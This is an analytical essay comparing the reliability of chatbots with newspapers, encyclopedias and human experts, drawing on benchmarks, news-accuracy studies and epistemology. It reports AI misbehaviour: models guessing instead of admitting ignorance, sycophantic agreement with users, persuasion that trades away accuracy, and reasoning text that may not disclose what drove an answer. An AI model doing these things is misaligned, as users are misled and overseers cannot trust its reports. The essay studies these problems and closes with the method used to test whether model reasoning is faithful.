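The gap also makes it harder to interpret tests of chatbots' medical answers. Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, reports a test in which a fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic". That alarming share is compatible with AMIE's success because diagnosing a prepared case and answering a health question are different tasks. To know whether a patient should use something else, you would also need to know how often a search engine or a hurried doctor gives highly problematic answers to the same questions.

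### How to read a guess rate

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, has the most detailed current figures on how well models answer factual questions. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in business, law, health, science, the humanities and software engineering, and marks each question as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. The company also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which is a guess rate because it counts wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model didn't answer correctly.

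People easily mistake this for the share of answers that are false. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. With a guess rate of 50%, it answers 20 of the remaining 40 wrongly and declines the other 20. It has then given 80 answers, and 20 of them, or 25%, are wrong. With a guess rate of 4%, it gives fewer than two wrong answers, and under 3% of its answers are wrong. In general, if $a$ is the share of questions a model gets right and $g$ is its guess rate, then

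$$\text{share of answers that are wrong} = \frac{g(1-a)}{a + g(1-a)}$$

The real guess rates from autumn 2026 are nearly this far apart. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which lets us work out the rest of this table.

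| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Guess rate | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 4% |

Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly and has the highest guess rate of the four. It still gives fewer wrong answers than Opus 5.5 because it has fewer questions left to guess at. Argon answers only half the questions correctly, but it often declines to answer instead of guessing, so the answers it does give are much more likely to be right.

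Which model is the better source depends on how much harm a wrong answer does you compared with the good a right one does. Fable is best when the harm is less than about three times the good, Carbon is best above that, and Argon is best from around four or five times. Someone settling an argument about a film and someone looking up a drug interaction could sensibly choose different models from the same table.

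A low guess rate doesn't show that a model has much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has one of the lowest rates on the test, probably because it has very little knowledge and often declines to answer. The rate can also change with the settings. Artificial Analysis measured 4% for Carbon at medium reasoning effort and 11% at high effort. Knowledge and guessing can increase together in a new release. From Google's Argon to its successor, Carbon, Artificial Analysis found that the share of questions answered correctly rose by 10 percentage points and the guess rate rose from 4% to 11%.

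These numbers are not the error rates you should expect in everyday use, because the test is designed to separate good models from better ones, and easy questions can't do that. An October 2026 update removed the questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell although the models had not changed. Every model in the table would make far fewer errors on ordinary questions, such as those about capital cities or the boiling point of water.

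Hard questions are hard for people too, though few of these tests include a human score. One that does is GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions that specialists wrote so that outsiders could not simply look up the answers. Artificial Analysis reports that people with PhDs got 65% right, and that skilled people from outside the field got 34% with the web to help them. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. By the end of 2025, the leading models were scoring above 90% on the hardest 198 questions. For a non-specialist with a question like these, a leading model is clearly a better source than a web search. The result doesn't extend to questions that a search engine answers well, which GPQA's writers tried to exclude.

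### Errors in the news

The best-known figure for chatbots and the news, 45%, comes from a study that the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published in October 2025. According to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, graded more than 3,000 answers about current affairs from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

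In the study, 45% of the assistants' answers had at least one significant problem of any kind, according to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025). Sourcing problems, such as a missing or misleading attribution, were the most common and affected 31% of answers. Factual inaccuracy affected 20%, and missing context 14%. Some answers had several problems, so these figures add up to more than 45%. *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025), by DW, one of the broadcasters that took part, therefore seems to overstate the result when it says that the assistants misrepresent the news 45% of the time. Still, significant factual errors in one answer in five is a poor record. The graders worked for organisations whose reporting the assistants were summarising, so they were well placed to spot distortions but not disinterested. The assistants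 dated from the first half of 2025, several generations ago.

To measure how often newspapers are wrong, Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon, sent articles from 14 American newspapers to people the reporters had used as sources. In *Accuracy Matters* (2005), he reported that the sources found errors in 61% of the local news and feature stories. About half of the stories contained a plain factual error, such as a wrong name, date or number. Other complaints were about emphasis or quotations out of context.

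The 61% and 45% figures don't show that chatbots are more accurate than newspapers. Maier's respondents counted small errors, while the broadcasters' journalists counted significant ones. People also have their own reasons for disliking how a reporter described them. Most importantly, the reporters had to find out what had happened, while the assistants only had to summarise what reporters had already published. An assistant that faithfully repeats a newspaper's mistake may pass a test of this kind, and its reader can get the newspaper's errors as well as the chatbot's own.

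Maier's figures undermine the common comparison between actual chatbots and an ideal newspaper. If you have been close to an event that the press later covered, you may have noticed an error in the article and still believed the next one you read.

NewsGuard's regular audits show that a measured error rate can change a lot even when little else has. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% in August 2024. But NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) put the rate at 20% a month earlier. A comparison ending in July would have found almost no change over the year. Each audit uses only about ten false claims, so the result depends heavily on which ones are circulating at the time.

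Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the chatbots had stopped declining to answer by August 2025, after declining 31% of the time a year earlier. Over that year, the share of responses that repeated the falsehood rose from 18% to 35%, and the share that refuted it rose from 51% to 65%. Counting only the answers the chatbots gave, the false share rose from about 26% to 35%, which is well short of doubling.

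NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that the 11 chatbots it audited in January 2026 repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. In the NPR test that summer, which also used NewsGuard's questions, chatbots failed to challenge the false claim 7% of the time. The NPR test used newer models, but the tests also differed. NewsGuard's regular audits mix neutral questions, leading questions and requests for help spreading the falsehood, and they include several less popular chatbots. For a reader who asks a popular chatbot sincere questions, the failure rate is probably closer to 7%.

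People arguing about AI search still cite a March 2025 test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, in which eight AI search tools answered more than 60% of queries wrongly (Fortune, 2025). The researchers gave each tool an excerpt from a news article and asked for details such as the headline, publisher and date. CJR's *We compared eight AI search engines. They’re all bad at citing news* explains that they deliberately chose excerpts that led to the original article within the first three results when pasted into Google, so Google could not have failed the test. The test fairly showed that the AI tools were bad at something Google did well, but it did not measure which was better in general. Given its age, it is now useful mainly as history.

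### Why these percentages can't be ranked

Error rates are hard to compare partly because researchers count different things. In 2005, *Nature*'s reviewers counted the errors in each article and found 162 in 42 Wikipedia articles and 123 in the Encyclopaedia Britannica versions. Maier counted stories with at least one error, Artificial Analysis counts questions, and the broadcasters counted whole answers.

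These choices can make equally accurate sources look very different. Suppose that 2% of a source's individual claims are false and that the errors fall at random. The chance that a piece containing $n$ claims has at least one error is

$$1 - 0.98^{\,n}$$

If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, a chatbot answer with ten claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one error, and a newspaper article with thirty claims has a 45% chance. Counting flawed pieces therefore makes the newspaper look more than twice as bad, even though the two are equally reliable claim by claim. The real difference is smaller than this calculation suggests because errors tend to cluster, since a writer who has misunderstood one thing will get related things wrong too.

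*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that had checked whether medical papers correctly describe the research they cite. About 17% of the descriptions were wrong, and about 8% were seriously wrong. Abu-Fadel mentions a study of Google's AI summaries in which about 11% of factual claims had no support in the pages cited beside them. The two rates are hard to compare, because a claim can be true without appearing on the cited page, and a medical paper usually makes harder claims about harder material than a search summary does. The 17% rate is a good reason not to assume that experts' citations are sound, but it gives little reason to prefer the AI summaries.

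Most of these figures also count all errors equally. *Nature*'s reviewers separated serious errors, such as a misunderstanding of an important concept, from minor ones. They found four serious errors in each encyclopedia, so Wikipedia's extra errors were minor, although eight cases are too few for the tie to prove much. A language model's extra errors may not be minor. A test like AA-Omniscience counts an invented court decision and a slightly wrong date as one wrong answer each. A model that made fewer but worse errors than a newspaper could still be the more dangerous source.

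*Nature*'s design is still worth copying in other respects. The two encyclopedias covered the same subjects, and the reviewers didn't know which article came from which. The broadcasters' journalists graded only chatbot answers, with no human-written ones for comparison. Their study could therefore show that the assistants made many mistakes, but not whether a person answering the same questions at the same speed would have made fewer.

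Tests built from false claims measure how often a source accepts a falsehood, but not how often it accepts a similar claim that is true. If chatbots accept 7% of false premises and 95% of true ones, their acceptance is good evidence that a premise is true, with a likelihood ratio of about 14. If they have learned to dispute more premises in questions about a war, and accept only 35% of the true ones and still 7% of the false ones, the ratio drops to 5. A chatbot that disputed every premise would have had a perfect score on the NPR test, even though its responses would not have helped users tell true premises from false ones.

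## Do the usual signs of a good source work on a language model?

Readers rarely have a measured error rate for their question, so they judge a model's answer with habits they formed on people, books and websites. Magnus examines five of these habits: checking whether a source has authority, whether it sounds like someone who knows the subject, whether the claim is plausible, whether the source is right about things the reader already knows, and whether other sources agree. He discussed several of these methods in a 2009 article about Wikipedia, and he now argues that chatbots undermine all five to some degree. His examples date from 2023, though, and some of his conclusions have held up better than others.

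### Authority

An established source has usually earned its standing by being right, and would lose it by being wrong too often. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't have this kind of standing because it has learned only how people talk and has "no model of the world". He asks readers to imagine a language model trained on everything people have written about chess, including games, commentary and gossip. It might play decently for a while, then make an illegal move or produce an anecdote about Bobby Fischer, because it represents the position on the board only alongside the commentary and gossip.

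The best evidence against Magnus at the time came from Kenneth Li and collaborators, who trained a GPT model only on records of Othello games and found that it had developed an internal representation of the board. Magnus accepts the finding but replies that a chatbot's training text also covers the history of the board game and criticism of Shakespeare's *Othello*. Any model of the board inside a chatbot is therefore, he argues, a small part of a model of discourse, and unrelated text can disrupt it.

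Mathematics has since made his position much harder to hold. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions two results from autumn 2026. One is AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. The other is a proof, in a form that a computer can check, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Imitating existing discussion would not be enough to produce these results, because that discussion didn't contain the answers. A model that helps to find such a proof must represent something about how the mathematical objects behave. But mathematics is a favourable case, because symbols capture its objects completely and developers can train a model on whether its proofs are correct instead of on how convincing they sound.

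*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes experiments in invented worlds with their own laws, including one where force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration. Models had to work out the laws from observations and then predict what would happen. In 105 numerical predictions across two of these worlds, no model got the direction of a change wrong, but the models did worse on the amounts. In one world they tended to miss that four kinds of decay shared a single rate, and they often failed to notice their own mistakes. A program that had learned only how people talk about physics should have done much worse on directions, since people mostly talk about the real world.

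The claim that chatbots model only discourse therefore looks wrong for current systems. That doesn't mean they have authority, because human authority also depends on fairly even competence across a subject, and chatbots' competence is uneven.

Magnus's other example was the literature review. He argued that a program must look things up to quote and cite, and that chatbots don't do this. Many chatbots now do search. Search aside, *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) cites a study in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its academic references when the questions concerned topics with a broad scientific consensus. But a chatbot that finds a page may still misjudge it. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. If a chatbot links to a page that supports its claim, the reader can at least use the old method of asking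 whether that page has any authority.

### Style and plausibility

Someone who can talk like a physicist has usually spent time around physics and learned some. Magnus takes this point from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who distinguish fluency in a field's language from the ability to contribute to the field. The two tend to go together in people, although some people have only the fluency. But training a language model produces expert-sounding prose whether or not the model has the facts. If an answer would be equally polished whether it was true or false, the polish isn't evidence either way.

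This verdict has held up best of Magnus's five. Current models write well about nearly everything, including subjects they often get wrong. Training may make the problem worse, since *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* reports that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) cites research in which users took fluent and confident presentation as a sign of credibility even when it was unrelated to accuracy.

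People can fake a trustworthy demeanour too. The philosopher Alvin Goldman warns about skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses in his work on how laypeople should choose between experts (Goldman (2001), in *Experts*). He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who thinks demeanour is least trustworthy where there is a lucrative market for it, as there is in court. Chatbot demeanour now has a similar market, because developers pay people to pick their favourite answers.

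Whatever the style of an answer, Magnus thinks implausible content still counts against it. When he asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, it told him that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. You can tell that this is wrong without knowing anything about the thesis. But this check catches only implausible errors, and Kalai and colleagues note that the best models rarely write nonsense, so most of their remaining falsehoods are plausible.

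If someone sincerely tells you something plausible and little depends on it, that may be reason enough to believe it. Magnus argues that this doesn't work for chatbots because they can't distinguish conjecture from assertion. A person will say "I think" or "I'm only guessing", but he thinks a chatbot's expressions of confidence have no connection to its claims.

Some 2026 models seem able to separate what they have learned from what they haven't. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, for instance, rarely guessed wrongly on Artificial Analysis' factual test, which would be hard to do otherwise. It is less clear whether an answer that expresses doubt is more likely to be wrong. Among the prompts that models failed in Kelly and colleagues' study, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39%, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. But the researchers didn't label the correct answers in the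 same way, so Anthropic's models may hedge just as often when they are right, in which case their hedging doesn't help the reader spot errors.

### The James-Rudner-Douglas thesis

In Magnus's fourth method, the track-record check, you ask a source about the parts of a subject you know, and if it gets those right, you trust it on the rest. This works on people because their knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where yours does.

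Testing a source on a topic you already know can fail with a chatbot, as Magnus's questions to ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis show. That name appears in only a handful of papers, all by Magnus. When he asked about the thesis directly, ChatGPT replied that it had no information, which was a good answer. The thesis is closely related to the argument from inductive risk, a much-discussed argument in the philosophy of science that how much evidence scientists should demand depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. When he asked about inductive risk first, ChatGPT often answered fairly well. But when he then asked how it related to the thesis, ChatGPT wrote several paragraphs that were often terrible. Someone who knew about inductive risk and tested the chatbot on it would have trusted it just before it began making things up.

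The example used ChatGPT 3.5, and Magnus reports that it worked from the program's release through the end of 2023. A chatbot that searches the web would probably find his papers today. But the coincidence he describes should be expected more generally with language models, because a reader who knows part of a subject usually knows the well-known part, which also has the most training text. The model is therefore likely to become unreliable at roughly the point where the reader's knowledge ends, and a reader who tests only familiar facts will find it more reliable than it is.

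Kelly and colleagues at Google provide better evidence about how well success on one question predicts success on the next. They wrote puzzles that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the puzzles into 136 families of four, with prompts that differ only in details such as names, layout or the order of clauses. They gave each of 18 models six tries at every prompt.

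Gemini 4 Carbon would get a typical prompt right on four tries out of four 93.8% of the time. Suppose its failures came in clumps, so that it had either mastered a family or hadn't. It would then get through about 94% of the families without a mistake. If its failures instead fell on prompts independently, the figure would be

$$0.938^4 \approx 77.4\%$$

The actual figure was 80.5%, much closer to independence than to clumping. So if you already knew a model's average, seeing it solve three versions of a puzzle did little to help you predict whether it would solve the fourth. When a leading model failed any prompt in a family, it usually failed only one of the four.

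The researchers picked prompts that had already made some model fail, so these rates are worse than a user should expect from everyday questions. About three-quarters of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, which matters little to someone asking about history. The best models also did well compared with people. GPT-6.2 Astra got 98% right on a single try, while people working with pen and paper solved 91% of the puzzles they saw.

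People and models differed in where they made mistakes. Human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64 across types of puzzle, so models tended to do worse on what people found easier. Models almost always got logical deduction right, which gave people the most trouble, but they struggled to count objects and read text in pictures, which people found easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reported an even wider gap on an earlier, harder visual test. People scored 96.1% on tasks such as counting tangled loops, and the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Newer models have replaced the ones in that test, but it shows how wrong you could be if you assumed that a program which writes good code can also count loops.

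A model's track record is still some evidence of its reliability. If you ask it 50 questions about Spanish history and it gets 48 right, you have a reasonable estimate of its accuracy on similar questions. But you don't learn which of those similar questions it will get wrong, and you learn very little about its accuracy on more obscure ones. Magnus goes too far when he says that reliability on one topic is little indication of what will happen next, but he is right that a few good answers don't establish expertise.

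### Comparing sources, and Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The last method is to believe only what several sources report. Magnus objects that consulting several chatbots is little better than consulting one. He also asks why someone who is going to consult traditional sources would consult a chatbot at all.

Even a source that makes things up can point you to things you wouldn't have thought to look for. In *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, Landes (2025) imagines a bored museum visitor who tries to sound clever in front of Monet's paintings of haystacks. He announces that the village in the background depicts both stasis and change. His companion studies the village and finds that it does. She has learned something even though he was making it up, because she could look at the painting herself. Landes concludes that people can use language models responsibly for things within their "epistemic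 reach", which are things they could establish for themselves with enough effort. This is sound advice, but it rules out most of the reasons people ask chatbots questions, since they usually ask to avoid that effort.

Goldman considers someone in a worse position than Magnus's reader. Two experts disagree, and the novice listening to them has no opinions on the subject that could serve as a test. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use:

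- the arguments the experts give
- whether other experts agree with them
- what third parties think of their expertise, including their credentials
- their interests and biases
- their past record

There is a good deal of overlap with Magnus's list, but Goldman adds arguments and interests, and he is more exact about agreement. Suppose experts $X$ and $Y$ both assert a claim $C$. Their combined likelihood ratio is

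$$\frac{P(X, Y \mid C)}{P(X, Y \mid \text{not } C)} = \frac{P(X \mid C)}{P(X \mid \text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, C)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } C)}$$

If $Y$ blindly follows $X$, then $Y$ agrees whether or not the claim is true, so the last fraction is 1 and $Y$'s opinion adds nothing. The fraction is still 1 if $Y$ agrees with $X$ 80% of the time when $X$ is right and 80% of the time when $X$ is wrong. A thousand such followers therefore add nothing to $X$'s opinion, and the same worry arises about chatbots trained on much the same text.

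Arguments are of limited help to a novice, who usually can't assess the premises. Goldman thinks the novice can still learn from how a debate goes. If one expert can rebut every point and the other can't answer any, the first probably knows more. He considers quick, smooth replies a much weaker sign. They are weaker still from a chatbot, because it can reply fluently within seconds to nearly any objection, even a correct one.

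Credentials help us judge whether to trust people because examiners have confirmed that a candidate has mastered a field's basic methods and facts. A model's closest equivalent is its benchmark scores. But while someone with a mathematics degree can nearly always count coffee mugs without having been tested on it, a model that scores well on mathematics benchmarks still needs to be tested on counting.

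Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence a novice has for judging them. A novice can't check the expert's claims when they are made, but some become easy to check later. He imagines someone predicting in 2000 that there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Hardly anyone could have assessed the prediction then, but anyone in Santa Fe will be able to on the day. Similarly, you can see that an air conditioner works after someone has repaired it, even if you have no idea how to repair one. Questions like these have countless possible answers, so repeated success is unlikely to be luck.

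This test applies to language models almost unchanged. If the code runs, or the dishwasher stops leaking, the advice was probably good. By the same reasoning, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be overwhelming evidence of mathematical ability. Inferring from past success that a model will answer the next question in the same field correctly is less secure, because it relies on the evenness that Kelly and colleagues didn't find. You also can't use the test on a claim about the seventeenth century, which will never get easier to check. A later paper, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic about novices in general, though it agrees with Goldman that they have little hope of settling the issue themselves.

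### Bluffing

Kalai and colleagues compare a model that makes up an answer to a student who bluffs in an exam. Both do better by guessing when a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank, and nine of the ten widely used language model tests that the researchers examined are scored that way.

They propose telling the model how sure it needs to be. If the required confidence is $t$, a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model that has a probability $p$ of being right should then answer when

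$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. Take a model that is 60% sure. With no penalty, an answer earns 0.6 points on average, so it should guess. If $t$ is 0.5, the penalty is one point and the average is 0.2, so it should still guess. If $t$ is 0.9, the penalty is nine points and the average is −3, so it should say that it doesn't know.

Even with a one-point penalty for wrong answers, a model can raise its expected score by giving answers that are only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Artificial Analysis uses this penalty in its published net score. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because Kalai and colleagues' argument also applies when a model has searched and found nothing conclusive.

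Some exams for people have also penalized wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. But Kalai and colleagues think people mostly learn to admit uncertainty outside school, where making up facts such as birthdays soon has consequences. People also usually bluff for a reason, such as to get a job or impress someone, and if you know the reason, you know when to be careful. A model's guesses have no such pattern, and it may invent a date even for someone who would have been happy with "I don't know".

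### Flattery and persuasion

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe or want, probably has the same origin as the confident tone. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so training on people's choices can reward agreement along with accuracy. Shao suggests that a fluent and confident manner encourages shallow reading, which makes it easier for such answers to confirm what users already expect. The lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether his court decisions were real plainly hoped for a yes and got one, but a single case can't show that his hope affected the answer. Karnatak and colleagues argue that a trustworthy system should keep its warnings when a user asks for reassurance or pushes back.

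Language models also sometimes accept false assumptions in a question. In 8% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' study, the model either accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle whose details had changed. People accept false premises too. When the researchers asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people who saw the question named a real treaty.

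When a person flatters you, you can consider what they want from you, but a model has nothing to gain from agreeing that your business plan is sound. Its developer may gain from users who enjoy the conversation and come back, but that applies to every conversation, so it doesn't help you work out which answers to doubt. Since a sycophantic model responds to the views you express, you can make flattery less likely by leaving your opinion out of the question. This is harder with a friend who has known your opinion for years.

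Persuasion is the best-measured of these problems. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers told each model which side to argue and randomly assigned it one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or supplying facts and evidence. They measured people's opinions before and after the conversation and compared the results with those of people who had no such conversation.

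Telling the model to use facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 points when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than ten otherwise. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, never added more than one point.

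Hackenburg and colleagues then used a language model and professional fact-checkers to assess more than 466,000 of the claims. The prompts and training methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A model told to keep producing facts for one side may run out of accurate ones, so this result doesn't mean that falsehoods are more convincing than truths. But it does undermine another everyday sign of a good source, since readers reasonably take plenty of specific detail to mean that somebody has done the research.

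These were 2025 models instructed to persuade, and someone who asks an ordinary question is in a different situation. But while everyone knows which side is paying a lobbyist or a barrister, users often can't tell whether a chatbot has been told to persuade them, because the company or campaign that sets it up can give it instructions they don't see.

### Which errors can a reader notice?

If you know who is paying for a source, you can tell which way its errors are likely to go. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Without knowing any pharmacology, you can discount a company's favourable findings about its own drug and take its unfavourable ones very seriously.

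Landes makes a similar point about a friend who wants people to think he is an insomniac, so he always claims to have slept less than he did. If he says he slept three hours, you learn that he slept longer, but you would learn nothing if he were saying the first number that came into his head. Most details that a language model invents are like that arbitrary number. They don't err consistently in one direction, so you can't correct for them.

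A lay reader is therefore better placed to suspect a slanted human account than an invented detail from a model, even if they couldn't say exactly what is wrong with the human account. But Goldman points out that a bias shared by a whole profession is much harder for outsiders to detect, because every expert they might consult has it. People also make plenty of honest mistakes, and a date that a newspaper gets wrong by accident is no easier to spot than a wrong date from a chatbot.

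Some of a model's errors are easy to notice, such as a miscounted row of mugs. Kelly and colleagues collected failures like this from social media before writing their own, and looked for ones that would shock people. But a user who can see the mugs is unlikely to believe the wrong number. The errors most likely to mislead are about obscure facts that the reader had no way of knowing, and these are unlikely to appear on social media because people don't notice them.

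## Can you question a model's reasoning as you would a person's?

If you can't tell whether a claim is right, you can ask the speaker how they know. Many people think you can't do this with a chatbot. In *I think AI has a trust problem that almost nobody talks about*, a thread on the forum of the training company DeepLearning.AI, one participant described recently having their roof replaced. Before hiring the contractor, they looked at his earlier projects, talked to his past clients and went through the specification with him. During the work, they could ask him what was happening. The participant thought all of this was very hard to do with a model, and asked why they should trust anything it produced.

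The inspection argument turns this complaint into three claims:

1. If you ask a person why they believe or chose something, the answer shows you their reasoning.
2. If you ask a model, the answer does not.
3. A source whose reasoning you can't examine deserves less trust than one whose reasoning you can.

If all three are true, a model deserves less trust than a person even on questions where the two are wrong equally often.

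### Do people know why they chose what they chose?

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When asked whether position might have affected them, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson found a similar effect when they asked 378 people about four different nightgowns.

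They also had 81 students memorise pairs of words. Students who had memorised "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when the researchers later asked them to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorising the words doubled how often students gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but almost none gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

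People also reported influences that weren't there. In another experiment, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Leaving a description of the baby's messy crib out of some copies made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage. Yet 86% of those who had read the description thought it had increased the passage's impact. Students whose copies lacked it predicted nearly the same effect when the researchers showed it to them afterwards. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people work out what would plausibly have caused their reactions, much as an outsider would, rather than looking up the causes in memory. They are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

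The psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall got people to explain choices they had not made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), they and their colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. People noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% counting suspicions they voiced afterwards. Some of the reasons they gave cited features that only the rejected face had. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped photographs as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the trick with jam and tea, and shoppers noticed no more than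 a third of the swaps.

These experiments are easy to overinterpret. Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they admit that they predicted the real influences no better than their subjects reported them. They also accept that some people may have denied the position effect to avoid looking silly, and that position was probably only one of several causes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical critique of the stocking experiment, argues that sceptics confuse the psychological causes of a decision with the process of deciding. On this view, a shopper may know how she compared the stockings without knowing what influenced the comparison.

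Recent evidence supports a more favorable view of people's self-knowledge. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people. In two of them, participants made 100 choices between rental homes that differed in nine ways, such as size and nearby traffic, and then reported how much weight they had given to each. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The correlation between a person's reported and actual weights averaged at least 0.80 in both studies (1 would be a perfect match). In a third study, which used real films, it averaged 0.57. Other participants saw all of someone's choices and could earn money by describing them accurately, but they did worse than the person who had made the choices. People must therefore have known something about their own choices that an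 outsider could not infer.

Together, the experiments suggest that people can often report what they deliberately weighed up but are bad at reporting influences that would never occur to them. If you ask a friend why she recommends a flat, she will probably tell you that she cares about light and quiet, but probably not that she saw it last on a sunny day. Asking "why" is therefore least useful for finding hidden biases, which are often what a suspicious listener most wants to find.

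### What questioning a person does achieve

People can also lie about their reasons, and listeners are poor at noticing. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of 206 documents covering 24,483 judges in *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006). The judges had no special training and had to decide on the spot whether someone was lying. They were right 54% of the time, correctly accepting 61% of truths and correctly rejecting 47% of lies. Since they also accepted the other 53% of lies, the likelihood ratio of "she seemed honest to me" is

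$$\frac{0.61}{0.53} \approx 1.15$$

This would raise the probability that someone is telling the truth from 50% to about 53%. Professional experience doesn't seem to help. *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006) combined 108 studies and found that police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than anyone else.

Questioning people is still useful, because you can learn from their answers even if they can't describe their own thinking accurately and you can't tell from their face whether to trust them. Suppose a friend tells you that two medicines are safe to take together. If you ask about the dose and she has no idea, you have found the limit of what she knows. If she read it in a leaflet, you can read the leaflet too. If she told you the opposite last week, you can ask what changed.

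The same is true of the roofing contractor. Someone replied in the forum thread that he was trustworthy mostly because a client could evaluate him by looking at his earlier work, agreeing on requirements, observing the results and stepping in if something went wrong. They thought testing and monitoring could give a different basis for trusting a model. The original participant had said much the same but considered it a poor substitute for dealing with a person.

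You can ask a model all of these questions too, but some work better than others. If it names a source, you can look it up. A model's consistency is easier to test than a person's, because you can ask the model the same question as often as you like. Its ignorance is harder to expose, because it can produce another plausible paragraph about nearly anything, as the lawyer who questioned ChatGPT found.

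### How researchers test a model's reasoning text

Reading the reasoning that many models write out with their answers may seem better than asking a person to explain a decision afterwards, and more like listening to someone think aloud. Whether it is better depends on the faithfulness of this reasoning text, the degree to which it reflects what actually produced the answer. The usual test has four steps:

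1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again from a clean start, adding a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning text discloses that the hint played a part.

This resembles the stocking experiment, since the researchers introduce an influence and look for it in the explanation. But Nisbett and Wilson could only show that position influenced shoppers as a group. Researchers can ask a model the same question with and without the hint, which gives them much better evidence about what changed a particular answer.

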